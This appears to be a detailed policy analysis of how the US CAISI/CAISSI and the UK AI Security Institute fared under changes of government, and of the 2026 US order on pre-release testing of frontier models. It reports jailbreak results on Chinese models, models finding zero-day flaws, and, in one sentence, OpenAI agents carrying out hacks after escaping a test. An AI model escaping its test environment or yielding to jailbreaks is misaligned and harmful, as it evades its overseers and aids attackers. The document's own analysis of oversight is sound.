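Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 contained seventeen tasks for CAISI. NIST's careers page groups them under measurement science, coordination between agencies, voluntary standards, security research, national security evaluations and analysis of global competition. CAISI was to work with developers to test their frontier models for national security risks, and to check adversaries' models for backdoors (hidden ways in for an attacker). It was also to study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with the Communist Party's positions, and to publish the results where appropriate.

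The plan gave the institute a place in Trump's own policy, which it had lacked since he revoked Biden's order. This made CAISI harder to close, because officials would have had to find someone else to do seventeen tasks the president had asked for. But the plan gave it no legal protection, since Trump could drop any of the tasks at will.

CAISI published its first assessment of Chinese models in September 2025, covering three from DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models tested. According to NIST, CAISI evaluated a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. CAISI also signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, to help evaluate AI before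 agencies buy it.

In March 2026 CAISI was inviting experts to contact it because its work on the Action Plan was expanding, Smith (2026) reported in the trade publication Executive Gov. Almost 14 months after the change of administration, the institute had lost its first director, its name and part of its remit, but it had kept its agreements with developers, gained new tasks and continued to publish.

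### A removed director and a halt to publication

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of CAISI. The White House removed him four days later, according to Transformer. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Chris Fall replaced Burns.

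In May the Commerce Department removed an announcement from its website that CAISI would test models from Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Transformer noted that the department gave no explanation. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on testing frontier models. Neither outlet suggested that the agreements had ended, so the removal probably deprived the public of information without affecting the testing.

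Trump signed the order on 2 June. It gave the director of the National Security Agency, which gathers signals intelligence, control over which models count as "covered frontier models", according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*. The following week, the Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order. One of these officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who had pushed with Treasury secretary Scott Bessent to give security more weight in testing.

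Other officials were angry with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI spoke to the administration about preserving CAISI's power. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser, warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models, no matter who did it. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, answered that the whole administration was "working closely together" and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

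A detailed account of what a new model can do in cyberattacks could help attackers, so security officials may reasonably want to read it before anyone else. That justifies withholding or delaying some findings, but officials stopped the whole series. The reason they gave should also have expired. Most of the order's deadlines were 30 days, and the White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August without releasing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In late November, the institute's home page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still listed no assessment newer than July.

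That July assessment was an exception to the halt. On 16 June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI finished testing it on 8 July, and NIST published the results on 17 July as *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

The staff placed GLM-5.2 and earlier models on one scale, where a gain of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher solves it about 91% of the time. On CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and in cyber tasks it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

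The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 would help develop software for cyberattacks, and it blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than the US models did. But it appeared harder to hijack or jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. The staff pointed out that anyone running an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards.

A scale that covers successive models provides a long record that helps people notice gradual change, although this one measures what models can do, not how often they misbehave. The assessment also covered a model that was already public, so it gave no warning about upcoming US releases. The Action Plan had called for published studies of Chinese models, which may be why officials allowed this one to be published. If so, the public sees the faults of foreign models but not those of American ones.

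CAISI continued to test US models in private, according to the Journal and Transformer, but it is hard to tell how well. Transformer pointed out that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found less, or it may have reported its findings only to the companies and other agencies. Published assessments from CAISI would have helped outsiders tell which.

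Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. Fall had resigned by early November after a few months in the post. The director of NIST is now also the institute's acting director.

### How CAISI became CAISSI

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, which directs agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" in their communications, websites and reports. The passage quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* defines super intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, so the change is one of vocabulary. Existing regulations and contracts keep the old term, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq.

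The institute's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, was on NIST's careers page by the next day. The initials "AI" in the name now stand for "Advancing Innovation". NIST announced that it was updating its communications "as directed". The second renaming thus took effect by 30 September and followed from a general instruction about words. Lutnick had announced the first renaming himself in June 2025, along with a new list of tasks, but the second seems to have come with neither a statement from him nor any new tasks. The list on the home page is almost the same as the 2025 one, with "SI" in place of "AI". The main other change is that it no longer names the Information Technology Laboratory, the part of NIST that was to help with voluntary standards.

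Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition of super intelligence, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The deadline was 28 November. Congress had not written the institute's name into law, so none of the changes of 2025 and 2026 needed its permission. If it had, the order could have changed the institute's website but not its legal name.

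### Closer to the White House

In October 2026 the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to a Reuters summary published by CNA. A Commerce Department official told The Information that Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the institute six months earlier, which would be around the time of Burns's removal. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Neither the White House nor the department immediately responded to Reuters.

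On 8 November the Associated Press reported that, according to two former government officials, the institute's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the institute. It sent a statement saying that Trump had set up his Super Intelligence Force and had commissioned his council of science advisers to report on risks. NIST's careers page still describes the institute as a research unit that reports directly to the NIST director.

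Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress the institute's findings, either for political reasons or to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute in New York, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a matter for national security officials, who work with discretion and secrecy, and that this pushes aside AI's risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Informal reporting also makes interference harder to prove. If a NIST director changes a report, a draft and a record of who approved the change will probably exist, whereas a phone call from a White House adviser may leave no record.

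The more hopeful reading is that staff who work near the president have more influence, and perhaps a better chance of funding. The events of summer 2026 partly support this. The Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and later reopened access to them. Transformer described these decisions as the outcome of a struggle among people with influence over the president, including Sacks, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Fall was reportedly briefed on the technical capabilities of one of the models, and his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline, but their results apparently had little effect.

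If The Information is right about Lutnick's invitation, however, the White House had already been involved in running the institute for six months. In that time, officials stopped its reports and gave it only a marginal role in the year's biggest decisions about models. Kratsios and Cairncross may have had little real control at first, and bringing three people into their offices might change that. But those three people would gain the influence, and the institute would lose them.

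The leadership of the Super Intelligence Force also weakens the case that the institute is gaining influence. The force's four leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the personnel office, according to Republic World's *Trump Announces Creation of Super Intelligence Force*. None of them comes from the Commerce Department. The institute could still gain influence, and that might be worth some loss of independence if its test results began to determine when a dangerous model goes on sale. There is no public evidence of that so far, while the loss of independence is well documented.

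Some work still reaches the public through partners. On 28 October Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the institute, which helps agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A public test is useful to other evaluators, but it does not show how a particular model scored when government staff ran it.

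### The institute on the five measures

| Measure | January 2025 | June 2025 | June 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Intact | Intact, renamed CAISI | Intact | Intact, renamed CAISSI |
| Legal duty | None: developers submit models by choice | None | None | None |
| Function | Tests before release, with two joint reports published | Testing kept, wider safety work dropped, foreign models added | Testing continues in private, public assessments halted | Probably as in June, with one further assessment, in July |
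| Capacity | $10 million a year, nearly all staff on probation | First director gone, most staff kept | About $15 million, second director since April | No permanent director, no team hiring, plans to move three senior officials |
| Independence | Publishes its findings, without legal protection | Still publishes, but the secretary has rewritten its mission | Badly reduced: the White House has removed a director and stopped reports | Mostly lost: staff asked to report informally to the White House |

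Legal duty did not fall because the institute had none to begin with. The capacity row is the least certain. NIST's careers page shows that none of the institute's six teams was hiring on 30 September, but a small office may have filled its posts. The institute kept some of its best people, including Christiano, who was still there in summer 2026. The Associated Press mentions departures but does not say how many.

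The change of government did limited damage to the institute. Between January and June 2025 it lost a director and the broader half of its remit, but that summer it appeared to have survived. The losses that now matter most, to its leadership and its freedom to publish, began in April 2026, 15 months into the same administration, and can't be explained by an election or a new cabinet secretary.

The most likely explanation is that models had become more dangerous and the institute's work had become more important. The Journal reported that models capable of carrying out cyberattacks, such as Anthropic's Mythos, had upset the administration's hands-off approach. In 2025 few senior officials needed to know the institute's assessment of a model. By mid-2026 an assessment could affect whether a company was allowed to sell its model, so several people in the White House wanted control over who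 wrote it and who read it. An oversight body may be safest when nobody powerful cares about its results, but it also does the least good then.

The change of government was partly responsible for the damage, though its effect came late. A different president might not have removed Burns or stopped the reports, and Burns's removal looks specific to Trump's quarrel with Anthropic. But any president would have faced pressure to give security agencies control of test results once models could carry out serious cyberattacks, and the institute would have had no more legal defence against a Democrat.

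The new Democratic majorities in Congress may soon be able to find out more. Incoming committee chairs have promised hearings and investigations on AI companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 1 December 2026). Committees can subpoena the unpublished assessments, but Congress would have to pass a statute to make the institute publish new ones.

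## The June 2026 order on testing models before release

On 2 June 2026, about 16 months after revoking Biden's AI order, Trump signed an order asking developers to let the government examine some of their models before release. It partly replaced what he had cancelled, but developers can decline to take part, and it deals mostly with hacking. Over the following months, his administration added export controls on one company's models, an unpublished testing framework and a voluntary accord with six companies.

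### Mythos and the draft Trump withdrew

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* describes the order as a clear response to Mythos and other increasingly powerful models. Defenders can use such a model to find and patch flaws in their own systems, but only if they get it before attackers do, so Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations through an early-access programme called Project Glasswing.

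In the spring, officials were already considering government review of new models and had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to press reports cited by Tom's Hardware, an early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory. By May the draft was voluntary but gave the government up to 90 days with each model. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May but called off the signing because he did not like "certain aspects" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). David Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, and other technology leaders had reportedly phoned him.

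The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences between the May draft and the signed order (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The signed order shortened the government's access from 90 days to 30 (some in the industry had wanted 14) and added the Commerce secretary to the chain of consultation. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had delayed the order but otherwise lost, since Trump signed "practically the same document". If the reports about the early draft are right, officials had given up on compulsion before Sacks intervened.

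### What developers can choose to do

The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. Officials develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other security officials and the president's science adviser.
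2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen critical infrastructure, such as the systems of hospitals and banks.

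The Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) lead the work. They only have to consult NIST, although staff at an institute within NIST had been testing frontier models since 2024.

Biden's threshold was based on the number of operations used in training, whereas the new one is based on what a model can do. This answers the objection that compute thresholds miss smaller models that are just as capable. But nobody can test a model's hacking ability until it is at least partly trained, while a developer can calculate the number of operations before training begins. The new threshold is also classified, so developers have to ask the government what it is. A model that is dangerous only in another way, such as by helping people make biological weapons, would not meet the threshold.

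Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't use this section as the legal basis for such a requirement, but the provision doesn't limit their powers under other laws.

The order has no penalty for staying out, but companies that decline might find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government's role in choosing partners could allow "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk shortly before the release of Mythos Preview.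 The label barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology, and the company had sued.

The order relies on existing appropriations. It tells the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, but the Congressional Research Service noted that the department had not specifically requested funds to run it in 2027.

### A licence for Anthropic and a request to OpenAI

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department did impose a licence requirement, using export law. On 12 June Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a model that Anthropic had just released to the public with safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees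 in the US. It could not screen out foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown published on Mondaq, a US company had warned senior officials that researchers could get around the safeguards and reach the model's full hacking abilities. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter gave no details. It also said that it had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government published no findings, so outsiders could not check which side was right.

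Mayer Brown's lawyers also doubted the legal basis for the controls. Commerce relied partly on its power to control exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, yet it required a licence for every foreign person in the world. It also treated use of a model over the internet as an export, although BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but the court had little time to rule while the controls lasted. Commerce exempted certain trusted partners for Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Lutnick then announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*), although the administration had just denied creating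 any system of preclearance.

OpenAI got milder treatment than Anthropic. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and tell the government who they were. OpenAI called this part of its continuing cooperation, and Fortune (2026) pointed out the contrast with Anthropic, which had no choice. But TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) relays a report from The Information that officials would approve customers case by case. OpenAI had good reason to agree, since the letter to Anthropic had gone out two weeks earlier.

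One innocent explanation for the difference is that Fable was already in public use when officials became alarmed, while OpenAI had not yet launched GPT-5.6 and could release it in stages. Still, nobody had published criteria for either decision, so other developers could not tell which treatment to expect. Anthropic itself wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

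### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the deadline of 1 August. Three days later the White House went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and those present agreed to it, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Semafor had expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*).

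The White House decided not to publish the framework. The order requires officials to keep the hacking tests secret, and the threshold for a covered model is also classified. However, Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Trump did not classify the framework itself. It makes sense to hide test questions and scores, since an attacker could use them to choose a model, but it is much harder to see a security reason for hiding who may take part and on what terms. CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

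What the public knows about its contents therefore comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them, mainly through Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but defines neither of those terms clearly.
- It excludes open models and states that it does not restrict them after release.
- Officials from several agencies carry out the review, not a single office.
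- Reviewers keep the models in high-security environments and log who uses them, and employees have limited access during the 30 days.
- The government wants versions that are as close to public release as possible.

The exclusion of open models matters most. US officials worry about open models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which would be unlikely to volunteer for a US review. Government staff can download and test those models after release, as the US institute has done. The exclusion is a bigger problem for American open models. A developer can't withdraw a model after other people have copied it, so the month before release would be the only time when a government finding could still change the outcome. Smaller developers worry instead that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

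The preference for nearly finished versions also shortens the warning officials get. Under the 2024 proposal, BIS would have learned of large training runs up to six months before they began. Now the government may first see a model a month before its developer gives it to partners. Until then, a company can use the model internally without telling anyone. Nolan notes that an unreleased OpenAI model was partly behind the hacks OpenAI's agents carried out after escaping a test. She suspects that the limits on employees would apply to the developer's own staff, which would partly close that gap during the review period. Only the text could settle this, and the limits may instead apply to government employees, since the order told agencies to guard against insider threats when they receive a model.

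The arrangement drew objections from people who disagree on most other AI policy questions. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants binding federal rules, complained that a rulebook does not work if only tech companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and predicted that it would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wanted a civilian agency in charge. None of the three could read the document, which made it harder for them to support their objections or drop them.

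### The White House Accord and the December deadlines

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Other executives, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, came to the White House but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. The signatories left open the possibility of its terms later becoming law.

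Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, including for unintended hacking. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator would each check that the monitoring works and report to an independent committee of the company's board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a single test method, so two companies with equally good reports may have passed very different tests.

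The accord covers the danger that a model might do things its developers did not intend, which the June order mostly leaves out. The accord also applies throughout development. But the auditors report to the board of the company that hired them, and the signatories did not commit to sharing the reports with the government.

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with three other senior officials. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. They are to coordinate federal policy to keep the US ahead in AI, and to deal with companies, consumers and religious groups on the government's behalf. They also have 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities, as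 the law firm Crowell & Moring explained in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

On 3 December officials met the six companies and set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the White House's account:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls.
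- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards in place. It will also "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee by then.

These dates make the accord easier to check, since reporters can ask whether a company has hired an auditor. They do not require anyone to publish the auditor's findings, and the White House announced no consequence for a company that misses a date.

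### The 2023 and 2026 arrangements compared

| | Reporting duty, 2023 | Order and framework, June and August 2026 | White House Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 training operations, or a very large cluster | The NSA director's finding that a model has advanced hacking abilities; reportedly closed models only | A company's signature |
| Information given | Training plans, clusters, security and red-team results, to BIS | Access to the model itself for up to 30 days, to several agencies | Reports from staff and auditors, to the company's own board |
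| Legal force | Compulsory, under the Defense Production Act | None | None |
| Publicity | Rules public, companies' answers confidential | Order public, framework unpublished, tests and threshold classified | Text public |
| Penalty | Fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison for wilful refusal | None, though refusal may cost contracts or early access to models | None beyond embarrassment |
| Who can end it | A later president, by signature, as Trump did | Any president, by signature; each developer can also opt out | Each company for itself |

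Under the 2026 order, officials with access to a model can run their own tests rather than rely on a red-team report, which reflects the tests a company chose to run. Section 4.2 of Biden's 2023 order did not require companies to give that access. But its reporting duty applied even to companies that would rather not cooperate, and it covered clusters and training plans, which the new order does not cover.

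### Did oversight come back by itself?

One could conclude that revocation did little lasting harm, since the administration that revoked Biden's order on its first day still ended up reviewing models before release. Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* calls the June order a "notable departure" for this administration. Levi and colleagues instead stress the continuity, because the Biden White House had obtained voluntary promises from developers in 2023 to test their models before release. The export controls went further than Biden's reporting duty, which did not let officials stop a release. On this view, the models themselves create the demand for oversight, so any president will face it.

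The evidence partly supports this. Trump's officials responded within about two months of Mythos Preview, but they were responding to a danger that a company had already demonstrated, and they rebuilt only what that danger seemed to require. The order has no equivalent of Biden's questions about biological weapons or self-replication. Gradual changes in how models behave may never cause the kind of alarm that Mythos Preview did in April 2026, so a government that waits for such an alarm could miss them. This is also a single case, and the company publicised its model's abilities. A less open developer might not have alerted officials.

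The opposite view is that revocation did its real harm by leaving a gap in reporting and ending compulsion. Nobody had to report a training run after 20 January 2025, and the June order contains no request that companies fill in the missing period, but it is less clear how much this harmed anyone. If BIS had finished the rule it proposed in 2024, Trump had left it in place, and Mythos Preview had passed the compute threshold, BIS would probably have known of the training in advance and received Anthropic's own results on finding software flaws. Officials might then have prepared months earlier. However, Anthropic already had a testing agreement with the US institute, so some officials may have known anyway. The missing reports would have been most useful from developers without such agreements.

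Even if the reporting duty had not been revoked, officials worried about Fable would have needed another legal basis for blocking it. The revocation therefore does not seem to be the legal reason for the improvised measures of June 2026. It removed the government's general power to demand information but not its power to interrupt a company's business.

Officials could still stop a model by letter but could no longer require its developer to answer questions about it. This is a poor combination because good information makes it easier for officials to use the stronger power sparingly.

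The major developers have cooperated so far, and the lack of a legal duty matters little while they do. It would matter more if a company behind its rivals decided that a month's delay was too long, or if the administration lost interest in the framework. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) argues that the order builds "significant institutional architecture" despite its voluntary form. The classified tests could become valuable if the NSA repeats them on each new model for years. But no law requires the next president to keep them, and because the framework is secret, outsiders might not notice if it lapsed.

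## The UK AI Safety Institute before and after the 2024 change of government

The UK institute had as little legal protection as its US counterpart when a new party came to power, but it has done much better since. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set it up in November 2023 without a vote in Parliament. Labour could have closed it just as easily after winning the July 2024 election, but kept it, renamed it and gave it more money. Labour has not passed the laws it promised, however, so developers still decide whether the institute gets to test their models.

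### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 Sunak's government announced a £100 million taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June, and in September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its advisers included the director of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, and Paul Christiano, who later joined the US institute.

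Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November, at the AI summit he hosted at Bletchley Park. It was the world's first publicly backed body of its kind, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. Its staff were to test advanced models, do basic research on AI safety, and share what they learned with other governments, companies and the public. They would test whether models could help with weapons or cyberattacks or harm society, whether their safeguards were weak, and whether humans could lose control of them. Ministers said the institute was not a regulator. They promised to fund it at the taskforce's annual level until the end of the decade if it could show it still needed the money, but this promise could not bind a later government.

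"Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," Sunak said of the institute in a New York Times interview, carried in The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Yet the institute could test only the models that companies chose to share. At Bletchley the leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release, but that agreement had no legal force.

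### What Labour promised and what it did

In opposition, Labour complained that these arrangements were too weak. Peter Kyle, then the party's technology spokesman, said in February 2024 that Labour would replace the voluntary agreement with a statutory code requiring developers to tell the government what they were testing for and hand over the results. In its election manifesto that June, Labour promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models.

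The new government set out its plans for legislation in its first King's Speech, on 17 July 2024. The speech included a commitment to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, but none of the roughly 40 bills announced with it was about them. In November Kyle, by then technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that a bill in 2025 would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body.

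The government did not introduce the bill. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed it to align with the Trump administration. By June Kyle was planning a broader bill, also covering copyright, for the next session of Parliament. But the session that opened in July 2024 ran into 2026, so there was no King's Speech in 2025, and Liz Kendall replaced Kyle as technology secretary that September.

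In April 2026 an MP asked whether developers should need independent safety assessments before building AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Kanishka Narayan, the junior AI minister, replied for the government that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use" (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). This leaves most of the work to the existing regulators of the places that use AI, such as hospitals and banks. The institute's role was to gather evidence about the risks. Regulating at the point of use is a reasonable way to deal with a faulty hiring tool, but it does little about a model that is dangerous before anyone has deployed it.

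On 7 September 2026 the government published an update on its AI work that listed no bill on frontier models. The next day, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not support a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel to ban the development of superintelligent AI, though they were considering narrower measures against national security risks.

Narayan went a little further in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, saying, "We will legislate wherever necessary." Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, responded that he had announced "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She added that even incident reporting was only under consideration, and might apply only to operators of essential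 services, not AI companies.

The same speech unintentionally supports her side. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that Parliament's early laws against child labour achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed four factory inspectors to enforce them. Britain in 2026 has the opposite problem with AI, with more than a hundred inspectors but no law that obliges developers to give them access.

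A week later, on 19 October, ministers tabled an amendment that might partly fill the gap, to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way for the government to understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical comment piece on the website UnHerd, Smith (2026) reads it much more broadly, as allowing ministers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order them to run tests and penalise those that refuse. If an energy company used a developer's model, the developer could count as one of its critical suppliers and fall under the bill.

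Both descriptions may be accurate, since ministers often take wide powers and say they will use them narrowly. The amendment is the closest Labour has come to keeping its manifesto promise, but it still falls some way short. Ministers planned to consult industry and make further regulations before the powers had any practical effect. The powers are also part of a cybersecurity law, so they probably suit hacking better than dangers such as help with biological weapons, and they would belong to ministers rather than the institute. Lord Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, proposed three amendments on statutory powers for the institute itself, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

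The promise of an arm's-length institute was the furthest from being kept. Andy Burnham moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, which put it closer to ministers than it had been under Sunak.

### The new name of February 2025

Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement gives the same date, though some accounts put the change in January, perhaps confusing it with the AI Opportunities Action Plan published that month. The government did not need Parliament's approval and formally notified it ten days later, through a written statement reproduced in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) and a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee.

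The announcement changed the remit as follows:

- **Added:** a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study crimes such as fraud and the making of child sexual abuse images; and work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, to assess the risks of frontier models.
- **Dropped:** bias and freedom of speech, which the government said the institute would not focus on.
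- **Kept:** the study of chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the testing of frontier models under voluntary agreements.

Kyle (2025) told Onwurah that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. The change may also have been diplomatic. Three days before the Munich speech, US Vice President JD Vance had attacked European AI regulation at the AI summit in Paris, and the UK had joined the US in declining to sign the summit's declaration. A British institute that had publicly dropped bias and free speech from its work was less likely to annoy the US government, which took "safety" out of its own institute's name four months later.

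The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected to the defence partnership. Its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) described it as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence and national security, and argued that such systems are themselves a security risk because they are vulnerable to cyberattack. Other critics objected to what the government had left out. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* pointed out that safety had also meant misinformation and AI's effects on society, and eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the change a move away from a risk-averse stance.

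Kyle replied that the work "won't change". He seems to have been right about the testing of dangerous capabilities, and the institute kept up some research on society. Its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 covers political persuasion and people's emotional dependence on chatbots. But his reply can't be entirely true, since the founding remit included harm to society and the new one ruled out a focus on bias. Anyone worried about unfair decisions by AI would now have to look to other regulators.

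AI Now's objection is harder to settle. The stated purpose of the defence partnership was to assess risks, and there is no public sign that the institute has helped the armed forces adopt models, but it does work with departments that want to use the technology it tests. The government also announced the renaming in the same press release as an agreement on AI and economic growth with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. An arm's-length body would have had some protection from the pressures these relationships create.

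### Burnham's reorganisation

The change of prime minister in July 2026 disrupted the institute more than the change of party had in 2024. Burnham dissolved the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the institute since its founding, and removed Kendall. He merged most of her department into a new business department under Jonathan Reynolds, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. Narayan kept the AI brief and became the first AI minister to attend Cabinet, but he now works for two departments, the Cabinet Office and the business department.

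Hogarth, still the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the decision "a big mistake", according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The Institute for Government estimates that a new department costs at least £15 million to set up, and that lost productivity adds to the cost. Evaluators with offers from AI companies have less reason than most civil servants to stay while the new arrangements settle.

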